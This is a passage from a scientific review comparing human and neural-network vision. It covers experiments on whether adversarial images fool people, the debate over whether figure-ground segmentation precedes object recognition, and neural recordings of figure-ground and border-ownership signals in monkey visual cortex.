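Studies of people have measured three different things. When a network classifies a picture as a cat, a person may also see a cat, may see an omelette but prefer "cat" to "truck" if those are the only options, or may see nothing recognisable but guess that a machine would answer "cat". Only the person who sees a cat has been misled in the same way as the network.

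Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. In most of them, people were told that a machine had labelled the pictures and had to guess which label it had given. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time.

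The task became much harder when people had to choose from 48 labels, but 88 per cent of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90 per cent in a version that asked "What is this?" *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) explains why these percentages are easy to misread. Someone who guessed at random on all 48 pictures would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. By that method, about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network more often than chance.

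On average, people agreed with the network on only about 10 per cent of the pictures in both versions, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. None of the 335 people agreed with it on half or more of the pictures. The network's label was, on average, people's ninth or tenth most common choice. Some pictures did resemble their label, including one that looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures.

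Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out labels. They tested this with 200 people, using ten of the fooling images and four labels per image. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano. When the other labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. When the other labels were objects that could share the visible feature, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The network had over 99 per cent confidence in its answer when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

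Agreement also depended on which pictures the researchers chose. In the second experiment, also with 200 people, they used two fooling images for each category, one that people had rated most like the category and one rated least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. In a third experiment, with 198 people in the analysis, agreement was 26 per cent for images made to fool ImageNet networks but close to the chance level of 10 per cent for images made to fool networks that classify handwritten digits. For a fourth experiment, the researchers made new images that looked like television static, and people could not match any of them to its category more often than chance.

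A perturbation or pattern that fools only one network may reflect a quirk of that network, so the fifth experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. The 100 people who chose among labels for objects with similar visible features still agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. Two networks gave the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a network and a person.

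Part of the remaining disagreement is about the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but suggest this may only be because human eyes cannot resolve such faint changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm makes some images that people can match to their labels and others that they cannot. They add that networks also fail after changes that are easy to see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

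None of this is a good test of the segment-first hypothesis. Most fooling images contain no object, so there is nothing to separate from a background. Guessing how a machine classified an image also may not involve the same process as recognising something. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and their participants may have noticed resemblances of this kind.

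Two of their other picture sets are more relevant. In one, a small patch of noise in the corner of a photograph could make a network classify a subway train as a milk can. People chose the network's label over a random one for about 73 per cent of these pictures, so they could evidently see something in the patch. If they still saw a train, segmentation could explain why, because the patch lies outside the train. The other set showed three-dimensional models with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. Agreement was lower, at about 60 per cent. In this set the misleading pattern was on the object, so segmentation would not have removed it.

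### Preferring one answer when forced to choose

Asking people to choose between two wrong answers can reveal effects of a perturbation that are too weak to change what they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this in part of an experiment with 38 people, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They perturbed a picture of an aeroplane, for example, so that networks would classify it as a dog. They showed it for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. With the perturbation size, ε, at 40, people chose the category the perturbation targeted more than half of the time. They also did so when the choice was between spider and snake, or between broccoli and cabbage.

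These perturbations were large and came from ten CNNs combined, which saw the pictures through a filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller ones, with ε between 2 and 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The versions differed in three ways across the experiments:

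- In the first experiment (389 people), both showed a cat, but one perturbation made it more cat-like to networks and the other made it less so.
- In the second (396 people), the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right.
- In the third (389 people), the two perturbations were towards different categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and people answered questions about both.

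The third design is the most convincing because people's choices tended to follow the category in the question. If they had been picking whichever version was sharper or more distorted, they would have picked the same one for both questions.

The effect was reliable but small. People chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. At ε = 2, people in the third experiment chose it 52 per cent of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The standardised effect on people at this ε was about 0.2 in each experiment, which psychologists usually call small.

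People also made few errors when they classified the perturbed pictures one at a time, even with ε at 16. They presumably still saw both pictures as omelettes, even though the perturbation influenced which one they judged more like a cat.

Some of this influence may come from faint traces of shape. In another experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made by a CNN with those made by a transformer. People clearly preferred the transformer's pictures as examples of the target category, with an effect of 0.91. The transformer's perturbations contained more edge-like structure, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with how much of it there was.

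These results suggest that people don't ignore spurious low-level features completely. But a bias of a few points is compatible with strong protection from these features, whatever its source. It is compatible with segmentation too, since people had to compare two nearly identical pictures and could look anywhere, including the background. Veerabadran and colleagues mention that perturbations may affect people less than networks because people separate figure from ground, have richer visual experience, perform a wider range of tasks or use recurrent processing. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

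### Changing what people see

A stronger test includes the correct answer among the choices. In the main part of their experiment, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a picture of a cat towards "dog", with ε at 32, and again asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed nearly all of its effect on networks. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the perturbation than with the control.

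Veerabadran and colleagues report what appear to be the same data, since the number of people matches in every group. They found that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points, a medium effect size of 0.66. They explain that the control is imperfect because a perturbation fitted to a picture may hide an important part of the object, while the same perturbation turned upside down may miss it. In a version without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5 per cent of perturbed pictures and 8.9 per cent of controls, so hidden details may account for some of the original effect.

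With enough time, people mostly see the right animal in these pictures. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Longer processing, including signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, might make people robust. Or people might remain just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that ordinary networks don't produce.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found support for the second possibility in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds without a noise pattern afterwards, and asked which of nine animal categories described it best.

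They limited the perturbation's total size instead of the change to any one pixel. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a size of 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is more than the largest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons.

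At this size, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected another adversarially trained network.

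People were misled almost as often when they saw the images for 800 milliseconds as when they saw them for 100. It is therefore unlikely that they were misled only because they had no time to finish segmenting the object. Segmentation could still have finished within the first 100 milliseconds and failed to help.

The contrast between the two kinds of network probably comes from the features they use. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on any feature that a small perturbation can reverse. An attacker has to make larger changes to sturdier features to fool such a network, and these features seem closer to the ones people use. If so, the experiment supports the claim that people rely very little on the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, because perturbations of the same size aimed at those features left people's answers almost unchanged.

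It is also debatable whether people were wrong, since "frog" is a reasonable answer if a perturbation has drawn recognisable parts of a frog into a photograph of a dog. When Gaziv and colleagues perturbed pictures of random noise, which contain no object, people chose the intended category 70 per cent of the time. A perturbation can evidently add something for people to recognise, and segmenting the picture would not remove it if people took it to be the object.

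A perturbation might also interfere with segmentation, which depends on the edges of objects. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up these edges or created new boundaries between textures, although they did not test whether this caused the errors. One could test more directly whether segmenting first protects against perturbations by leaving the edges intact and confining equally strong perturbations to either the object or its background.

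## Whether people separate objects from the background before recognising them

One argument for segmenting first is that comparing every possible region of an image with memory would be wasteful. Suppose a photograph divides into 20 patches of fairly even colour. An object could be any of the more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of these patches. Most combinations, such as a dog's ear and a distant cloud, are not objects.

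The visual system could select a few candidate regions without knowing what they are. Rubin reported that people tend to see smaller regions as figures, and later studies found that symmetry and convexity also matter. *Figure-Ground Organization and Object Recognition Processes* (Vecera and O'Reilly, 1998) describes the traditional view, in which the visual system uses cues like these to pick out figures and then compares only the figures with stored objects.

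Vecera and O'Reilly cite Palmer and Rock (1994) for the claim that separating an object from the background must logically come before recognising it. The argument is that a stored representation of an object needs input from the part of the visual field where the real object is. Vecera and O'Reilly call input from anywhere else "spurious" and presume that it makes the object harder to recognise. This is close to the hypothesis that people avoid spurious features by segmenting first, but it concerns irrelevant input in general, whether or not that input predicts a category.

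Memory needs input from the right region, but an earlier stage doesn't have to finish labelling that region as the figure first. The earlier stage could pass on an unfinished result, or the visual system could compare several overlapping regions with memory at once and keep the best match. Only experiments can show which of these happens in people.

### Which side of the border looks like the figure

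The psychologist Mary Peterson and her colleagues showed people displays such as a rectangle divided down the middle by a winding border, with black on one side and white on the other. The border traced the outline of a standing woman on the black side and nothing in particular on the white side. When asked which region looked like the figure, people tended to choose the familiar one. If the visual system always selected a figure before using memory, it could not favour the black region for looking like a woman.

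People might have seen the familiar region as the object for another reason, such as its being more convex than its neighbour. Peterson and her colleagues therefore also showed the displays upside down, which makes a familiar shape harder to recognise but doesn't change the area, symmetry or convexity of the regions. With upside-down displays, people chose mainly by cues such as symmetry and area. Since these cues were the same in both orientations, they can't explain why people saw the familiar region as the object more often when it was upright.

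Another possibility is that people saw one region as the figure, recognised the woman in the other, and reported the region they had recognised. An experiment by Peterson, Harvey and Weidenbacher (1991) makes this less likely. People looked at each display for 30 seconds and reported whenever figure and ground changed places. They saw the familiar region as the figure for longer when the display was upright, and the region favoured by the other cues for longer when it was upside down. Vecera and O'Reilly accept this as evidence that familiarity affects which region people see as the figure, because people reported this directly. But 30 seconds is long enough for people to recognise the woman and for this to influence later reversals, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people choose the first figure.

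*Must Figure-Ground Organization Precede Object Recognition?* (Peterson and Gibson, 1994) studied that first choice by varying the symmetry and familiarity of the two regions. Each display appeared for 14, 28, 57, 86 or 100 milliseconds, followed immediately by a second pattern.

Symmetry and familiarity both had reliable effects at an exposure of 28 milliseconds, but neither did at 14 milliseconds, presumably because people had too little information to use either. If the visual system used symmetry to choose a figure and only then used memory, familiarity should need a longer exposure than symmetry, but the two effects first appeared at the same exposure. The three longer exposures don't show which came first, because both effects were already present by then. Familiarity did not dominate symmetry, so memory seems to have been one cue among several.

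This is good evidence against a slow sequence, but the two shortest exposures were 14 milliseconds apart, so the experiment could not detect symmetry acting first by less than that. The brain also continues to process a picture after it disappears, and the second pattern may interrupt some processes more than others. The experiment therefore measures how long people must see the display for each cue to have an effect, which may differ from when the cue acts.

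Peterson and Gibson's earlier experiment, from 1991, also gave a different result. Familiarity had much less effect at exposures shorter than 150 milliseconds, when people relied mostly on symmetry. We would expect this if people always separated objects from the background before recognising them. Vecera and O'Reilly mention both results but don't explain why the minimum exposure differed so much.

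### How memory could influence the figure

Peterson and Gibson suggest that recognition may begin on both sides of an edge before the visual system has determined which side is the figure. In Rubin's drawing, the visual system would find the parts of a face on one side of the contour and the parts of a goblet on the other, then compare both sets with memory. A match would count in favour of that side being the figure, as symmetry does. This would solve a problem for recognition-by-components and similar theories, which require the object's side of an edge to be determined before its parts can be found.

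In 1975, Irvin Rock suggested how familiarity could affect which region people see as the figure even if segmentation always comes before recognition. In his account, the visual system unconsciously treats one region as the figure and compares it with memory. If it finds a match, it tends to keep that region as the figure; otherwise, it tries the other region. People are aware only of the outcome. Brief exposures don't rule this out, since the switching could continue after the display has gone. Rock's account would also preserve much of the protection against spurious features expected from segmenting first, because the visual system would never compare the whole image with memory at once.

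Familiarity could also influence which region people see as the figure without any memory of whole objects. Mozer and colleagues (1992) built a network called MAGIC that learned to separate two overlapping shapes by learning which edges tend to belong together. It had no stored objects, yet Vecera and O'Reilly report, from a personal communication with Mozer, that it separated familiar shapes faster than less familiar ones. People could have learned similar regularities. Turning the displays upside down wouldn't distinguish the effect of these regularities from that of object memories, because people would have learned both mostly from upright objects. Vecera and O'Reilly think that knowledge of edges and of objects probably both contribute.

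### A model with feedback from memory

Vecera and O'Reilly's own explanation is that memory influences the choice of figure while the visual system is still making it. They built a small network to show that this could work, without claiming that it copied human vision in detail. The network has three layers:

- **Boundary layer.** These 712 units respond to edges. Each vertical edge has one unit for a figure on its left and another for a figure on its right. Horizontal edges have units for a figure above and a figure below.
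- **Figure layer.** These 192 units form a 12×16 grid. An active unit means that its patch of the image belongs to the figure.
- **Object layer.** Each of its two units stands for one familiar shape in its upright position.

A typical CNN passes signals through its layers once, from the image to the answer. In this network, every connection runs in both directions with equal strength, and the units update their activity over and over until they reach a stable pattern. On each cycle, a unit adds up its inputs:

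net input = sum of (connection weight × activity of the sending unit) + bias + input from the image

The bias is a fixed number, and a negative bias makes the unit harder to activate. An S-shaped function converts the net input into a target between 0 and 1, and the unit moves a quarter of the way towards that target at each step. Without random noise, a unit that starts at 0 and has a constant target of 1 would reach 0.25, then 0.44, then 0.58. The actual network adds noise that starts strong and then fades, which makes the network less likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

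When the network receives a display with a familiar shape on one side of the border, it settles roughly as follows:

1. The border activates the boundary units for both sides equally. Units that put the figure on opposite sides of the same edge inhibit each other, so neither side has an advantage yet.
2. Each boundary unit excites the figure units on its own side and inhibits those on the other. Neighbouring figure units also excite each other. Parts of both regions become weakly active.
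3. Active figure units in the familiar region excite the object unit for that shape. Each connection has a weight of 10 and the object unit has a bias of −250, so 25 fully active figure units bring its net input to 0, which gives a target of 0.5. Each region covers 48 figure units, so this takes just over half of the shape.
4. The object unit excites the same 48 figure units in return. They then strengthen the boundary units that put the figure on their side, and these suppress the opposing ones.
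5. One side wins. In an example that Vecera and O'Reilly plotted, most of the change occurred between cycles 150 and 200, out of 400. Gradual processing can therefore still end in a fairly sudden choice, which fits people's impression that one region simply is the figure.

In the first simulation, the familiar region became the figure in 80.1 per cent of usable trials when upright and 58.3 per cent when upside down. The researchers discarded about a third of the trials because the active figure units didn't exactly match either region. A later version, which limited how many units could be active at once, failed in only 3.5 to 6 per cent of trials. In that version, the familiar region became the figure 79.1 per cent of the time when upright and 65.0 per cent when upside down. The upside-down region probably still became the figure more than half the time because it partly overlapped the stored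 shape.

To imitate brief exposures, Vecera and O'Reilly stopped the network early. Orientation made no reliable difference after 25 cycles, but it did after 50, 100 and 400. One would expect a minimum exposure, because object units can't influence the figure layer until it has some activity. But these displays had no symmetry cue, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the most important result from 1994, that symmetry and familiarity first took effect at the same exposure.

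### Can feedback overrule the image?

Peterson and Gibson had considered feedback and rejected it because they thought signals from memory could help an earlier stage reach its result but not change that result. A well-known model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart seemed to support them. In that model, stored words can fill in a hidden letter but don't turn a clearly visible "mave" into "wave".

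Their 1993 experiment tested familiarity against depth using stereograms, which show each eye a slightly different picture so that one region seems nearer. People usually see the nearer region as the figure. In black-and-white stereograms, when the unfamiliar region was nearer, people saw each region as the figure about half of the time, so familiarity was strong enough to offset depth. In random-dot stereograms, where only the difference between the two eyes' pictures reveals the border, people almost always saw the nearer region as the figure.

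Vecera and O'Reilly added a depth layer to their network and obtained a pattern similar to people's. With black-and-white displays, the nearer region became the figure more often when it was the familiar one than when it wasn't, by 47 percentage points in the model and about 30 in people. With random dots, the difference was 0.5 points in the model and about 6 in people. In the model, a visible border supports both regions, so it partly activates the object unit for the familiar shape, and that unit can then oppose the depth cue. Without such a border, the object unit gets too little input to become active when the unfamiliar region is nearer.

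This answers the objection that feedback can't change the outcome. The model also predicts that memory can compete with other cues only if something in the image is ambiguous or if instructions or expectations have already activated the memory.

According to Vecera and O'Reilly's summary, Peterson (1999) argued that figure-ground processing does not come before object processing in their model, because the displays are ambiguous. In the model, the border supports both regions equally, so apart from noise, nothing favours either one until an object unit responds. Memory therefore determines which region becomes the figure, although an earlier stage was supposed to do this.

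They replied in 2000 that the model doesn't depend on complete ambiguity. They reported further simulations, and an experiment in which memory influenced which region people saw as the figure even when the display contained other cues. They also said that "before" meant the order of the layers. They defend the model well, but give up much of what the segment-first hypothesis needs. If "before" refers only to the order of the layers, the visual system may already be using memory to process a region that it will later treat as background.

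The two accounts still disagree about where memory gets its input. In Peterson's account, it comes directly from edges, while in Vecera and O'Reilly's it comes from regions that are already partly figure. Vecera and O'Reilly concede that their model doesn't refute hers, but prefer their own because it needs no additional stage. That is a fairly weak reason when both accounts explain the same reports. A better way to decide between them might be to use a cue so strong that one region is background from the start. If a familiar shape in that region still activated memory, this would favour Peterson's account, since the region would have had almost no chance to become figure.

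The model also suggests that robustness to a stray pixel may have little to do with the order of processing. A pixel that activated one figure unit would add at most 10 to the input of an object unit with a bias of −250. It would make almost no difference because the object units respond to whole shapes. If Vecera and O'Reilly had added object units that responded strongly to one coloured pixel, putting the figure layer first would have helped only when the pixel lay outside the figure.

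### Detecting and categorising at the same speed

Displays with two regions are unlike ordinary photographs, and they test whether memory affects segmentation, not whether segmentation or recognition finishes first. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2003), in *Visual Recognition*, tested the order by comparing three tasks. People had to detect whether a picture contained an object, categorise the object (as a car or a dog, for example), or identify its particular kind, such as a German shepherd among other dogs. If people segment an object before categorising it, and segmenting is enough to detect it, they should need less time to detect it than to categorise it.

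The pictures were grey photographs with varied backgrounds, and nobody saw the same one twice. Each appeared for 17, 33, 50, 68 or 167 milliseconds, followed by a second pattern. In the detection task, half of the pictures were scrambled photographs with no object. Because some tasks are easier to guess than others, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher corrected the scores:

corrected accuracy = 100 × (hits − false alarms) ÷ (1 − false alarms)

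Someone who says "object" for 80 per cent of the objects and 20 per cent of the textures scores 100 × (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 75, and someone who says "object" equally often for both scores 0.

In the first experiment, 15 people categorised objects from ten categories about as accurately as they detected them, at every exposure time. Identification required longer exposures. Categorisation could still have been slower than detection if it needed the same exposure but more processing afterwards. A second experiment therefore gave every task two possible answers and measured reaction times as well as accuracy. People took about as long to detect a car as to distinguish it from unrelated objects, or even from boats and planes.

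The results were less consistent for other categories. At some exposure durations, people were slower or less accurate at distinguishing dogs from birds and fish than at detecting dogs. They also took longer to distinguish guitars from pianos and trumpets than to detect guitars at three of the five durations. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher concluded that as soon as people detect an object, they recognise it as belonging to a category slightly broader than "dog" or "guitar".

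The second pattern might have erased the result of early processing and forced people to rely on later processing for both detecting and categorising. A third experiment, with 24 people, omitted that pattern. Accuracy was close to perfect, and reaction times for detecting and categorising still didn't differ reliably, while identification took about 100 milliseconds longer. These comparisons rely on finding no difference, and groups of 15 or 24 people could miss a small one.

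### Success and failure on the same trial

Two processes can take the same time on average and still be separate, so in a fourth experiment Grill-Spector and Kanwisher asked 12 people two questions about every trial. An object appeared briefly in one of two intervals, and random dots appeared in the other. People said which interval had contained the object (detection) and whether it was a car or a face (categorisation). In another version, every object was a man's face, and people said which interval had contained it and whether it was Harrison Ford (identification).

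The table shows the percentage of correct answers in one task, depending on whether people got the other task right on the same trial. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task scored | Other task | 17 ms, other task right | 17 ms, other task wrong | 33 ms, other task right | 33 ms, other task wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Categorisation | 75 | 58 | 90 | 62 |
| Categorisation | Detection | 70 | 52 | 90 | 62 |
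| Detection | Identification | 73 | 68 | 90 | 85 |
| Identification | Detection | 50 | 42 | 75 | 48 |

The third row shows detection finishing before identification. At 33 milliseconds, people who failed to identify the face still detected it 85 per cent of the time. If detection also came before categorisation, people should often have detected an object without knowing whether it was a car or a face. But when they got the category wrong, they detected the object only 62 per cent of the time. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher treat this as no better than chance, although it is somewhat above 50 per cent and is based on few trials, because people usually got the category right.

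Two separate processes could also succeed and fail together if both worked less well when a person blinked or a picture was unclear. The comparison with identification partly rules this out, because blinking should also have linked detection to identification, but detection depended much less on identification.

Grill-Spector and Kanwisher suggest that a single mechanism both segments and categorises objects. They cite a computer model by Borenstein and Ullman (2002) that stores small fragments of familiar objects, with each part of a fragment labelled as figure or ground. If a fragment of a horse's neck matches part of a picture, the match suggests both that there is a horse and where its edge lies, so neither segmentation nor categorisation has to come first.

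One of two other explanations they discuss is that segmentation happens earlier, but people become aware only of the output of a later categorising stage. People would then report both results at the same time even if the brain finished segmenting before it began categorising.

The second explanation does not require segmentation. Suppose the visual system has one set of detectors for cars and another for faces, with little overlap. A response from the car detectors would show both that something is there and that it is a car. Detection and categorisation would then be equally easy as long as the categories were very different. Telling one face from another would be harder because different faces activate many of the same detectors.

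### Upside-down objects and similar categories

The last explanation implies that people should perform differently on detection and categorisation when the categories are similar or the objects are hard to recognise. Later experiments found this in both cases. The Temporal Dynamics Learning Center's *Knowing An Object Is There Does Not Necessarily Mean You Know What* describes experiments in which Michael Mack, Isabel Gauthier, Javid Sadr and Thomas Palmeri (2008) showed people upside-down and blurred objects. People could detect these objects before they could categorise them. Turning the objects upside down made categorisation less accurate across a range of exposures but had no significant effect on detection. Blurring harmed categorisation more than detection. It's hard to see why these changes would affect categorisation so much more than detection if a single mechanism produced both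 answers.

Bowers and Jones (2008) kept the objects upright and varied what people had to distinguish them from. People distinguished dogs from buses as fast as they detected dogs, but took longer to distinguish dogs from cats. The time needed to recognise a dog therefore depends on the alternatives. A rough outline or a glimpse of fur is enough to tell a dog from a bus, but not from a cat.

This also weakens the trial-by-trial result, because cars and faces are about as different as buses and dogs. When Mack and Palmeri (2010) repeated that kind of experiment with more similar categories, such as dogs and birds, people often detected an object without categorising it correctly.

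The breadth of the category also matters. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (2009) notes that the researchers in this dispute had tested categories such as "dog" or narrower ones, and reports that people spot an animal faster than a bird. A person might therefore know that something is an animal before knowing that it is a bird, and segmentation could come before the second judgement but not the first.

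One judgement can also take longer than another that begins at the same time, because the evidence for it accumulates more slowly. For example, people might start collecting evidence that an object is present and evidence that it is a dog and not a cat at the same time, and make each judgement once they have 100 units. If the first kind arrives at 2 units per millisecond and the second at 1, the judgements will take 50 and 100 milliseconds. Mack and colleagues (2009) found signs of this when they compared general and specific categories. People had to answer at a signal, which came at different delays after the picture. They began to do better than chance at about the same time for both kinds of category, but improved faster for general ones. So the experiments with upside-down objects and similar categories show that detection can be easier than categorisation, but not that it is an earlier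 stage.

### Why detection is an imperfect measure of segmentation

These results bear on the segment-first hypothesis only if detecting an object is evidence of segmenting it. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher made their object-free pictures by cutting photographs into 225 squares of 8×8 pixels, or into 14,400 single pixels, and shuffling them. The single-pixel version looks like television static. A person could distinguish a photograph from it by noticing a smooth patch of sky or a long contour, without finding any object's edges. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher acknowledge that people could in principle use such low-level information.

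If people detected objects without first separating them from the background, detection would be easier than segmentation. This would strengthen the case against a strict sequence for simple categories, because people categorised cars as quickly as they detected them. But it would weaken any support that the upside-down objects give to segmenting first. People might detect an upside-down chair from its long edges well before they separate it from the room, so we couldn't infer from fast detection when they segmented it.

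Detection might instead take longer than segmentation. People may report seeing an object only once they have recognised it, even though the instructions told them they didn't need to recognise it. Segmentation could then finish before detection without affecting the measured times. The same result can therefore count for or against the hypothesis depending on how people perform the task, which reaction times don't reveal.

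A better task would test whether people know where the object is. For example, researchers could flash a photograph, mark a point near the object's edge, and ask whether that point was on the object or the background. They could then compare accuracy on this task with accuracy at naming the category. *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category at the Break* comes closer to this test. It used continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye temporarily keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness. As its title indicates, people could locate an object when it broke through without necessarily being aware of its category. However, locating an object requires less than tracing its outline, and objects rarely come into view this way in everyday life.

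### Which orders of processing survive

Two findings best distinguish the possible orders of segmentation and recognition. A familiar shape can influence which region people see as the figure, and people can sometimes detect an object without being able to categorise it. The table shows which of these findings are compatible with each order, assuming detection is at least a rough guide to segmentation.

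| Order | Familiar shapes influence the figure | Detection without categorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sequence | no | yes |
| Overlapping stages without feedback | no | yes |
| Interaction in both directions | yes | yes |
| One shared process | yes | no |

The evidence best fits an interaction between segmentation and recognition. When an object is upright and familiar, memory can help determine its edges. When it is upside down, people can still use other cues, such as symmetry and convexity, to pick out a figure, but they take longer to categorise it. Peterson's proposal that recognition begins on both sides of an edge would fit just as well, since it also allows people to see figures that match nothing in memory.

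If people finish segmenting an object before they start recognising it, then explaining both Peterson's displays and the equal speed of detection and categorisation requires extra assumptions, such as Rock's unconscious switching between regions together with a delay before people become aware of the segmented object. Both are possible. If the two stages overlap, a large overlap can explain the equal speed, but feedback is needed to explain why familiar shapes tend to become figures. MAGIC may be an exception, because a segmentation stage that had learned about familiar edges wouldn't need feedback from memory.

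The results for upside-down objects are hard to reconcile with a completely shared process for separating and recognising objects, but a partly shared one remains plausible, particularly for upright objects from very different categories. Borenstein and Ullman's fragments could supply an early guess about both the category and the outline, which other cues would then refine. Separation and recognition would then interact, and people in these experiments would report the object and its general category at almost the same time.

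## The timing of segmentation and recognition in the brain

A reaction time includes every step from seeing an image to pressing a button, so it can't show whether the brain separated an object from its background before recognising it. Electrical recordings track the two processes more directly. Researchers record single neurons in monkeys with fine electrodes in the visual cortex. In people, they mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the combined activity of many neurons from the scalp.

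### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

Visual signals enter the cortex in area V1, at the back of the brain. They continue to V2, V4, and then inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to particular shapes. Each V1 neuron responds to a small part of the scene, its receptive field. Neurons in later areas have larger receptive fields, much as units in the later layers of a CNN do.

The first wave of activity along this route is the forward sweep, which resembles the single pass of signals through a typical CNN. Recurrent processing includes feedback from later areas to earlier ones and signals that neurons exchange within an area. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can reach the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual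 stream* points out that recurrent activity then overlaps with the forward sweep, which makes the two hard to separate.

The order of segmentation and recognition depends partly on which of them needs recurrent processing. If the feedforward sweep is enough to recognise an object but segmenting it requires feedback, people could recognise the object before they have finished segmenting it.

### Stronger responses inside a figure

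In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, Lamme (1995) recorded from V1 while awake macaques looked at a screen of short slanted lines or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines slanted differently or the dots moved in another direction, so the square stood out as a figure. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to it. Almost every neuron responded more strongly when its receptive field lay on the figure than on the background.

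Edge detection can't explain this difference. Lamme compared receptive fields at various distances from the square's border and found the extra response only inside the square. An edge detector should have responded about as well just outside the border as just inside it.

The extra response comes fairly late. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* summarises experiments by Lamme and Roelfsema in which the same V1 neurons responded in three phases. They distinguished the slant of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, responded to the border of the square at about 80 milliseconds, and responded to the square as distinct from the background at about 120. Removing visual areas beyond V1 left the first two responses intact but abolished the third. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (Lamme, Zipser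 and Spekreijse, 1998) reports that anaesthesia suppresses the third response too. This sign of segmentation therefore probably depends on feedback, and the forward sweep has already reached IT by the time it appears.

The brain also seems to enhance its response to a figure before it suppresses its response to the background. Poort, Self and colleagues found this order in V1 and V4 in *Texture Segregation Causes Early Figure Enhancement and Later Ground Suppression*. If the same holds for photographs, signals about background features reach higher visual areas before the brain has suppressed them.

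The evidence from other species is mixed. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* reports that mice can detect figures and that their V1 responds more strongly to them. In people, *Image Segmentation Based on Relative Motion and Relative Disparity Cues* found clear enhancement along a figure's boundary and weaker enhancement towards its centre, but the evidence that enhancement covers the whole surface is ambiguous. Early visual cortex seems to contribute more than once. In *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) briefly disrupted human V1 and V2 with magnetic pulses at different moments and identified two periods when the disruption mattered.

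### Which side of an edge is the object

An edge with light on its left and dark on its right might belong to a light square on the left or to a dark square on the right. Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt (2000), in *Coding of Border Ownership in Monkey Visual Cortex*, found neurons that distinguish these two cases even though the edge in their receptive field is the same. More than half of the neurons in V2 and V4 did so, as did 18 per cent in the top layers of V1. The difference emerged less than 25 milliseconds after the neurons began to respond.

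Squares on a plain screen are easy to segment, so Williford and von der Heydt (2016), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, tested 140 V2 neurons in three macaques with photographs as well. A recording went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers isolated one neuron, located its receptive field and found which orientation of edge it preferred.
2. The monkey looked at a fixed point for three or four seconds to earn juice. Meanwhile, pictures appeared for 300 milliseconds each, with 200 milliseconds between them.
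3. Some pictures placed one edge of a square on the receptive field, with the square on either side. Swapping the colours of the square and the background kept the edge itself identical.
4. Other pictures placed the edge of an object in a photograph there. Rotating the photograph by 180 degrees moved the object to the other side. Versions with inverted colours controlled for which side of the edge was brighter.
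5. A third set showed only the small patch of the photograph that covered the receptive field, to test whether the neuron needed the rest of the scene.
6. The researchers subtracted the neuron's response with the object on one side from its response with the object on the other. If a neuron fired 40 times a second with objects on the left and 25 times with objects on the right, for instance, its border-ownership signal would be 15 in favour of the left.

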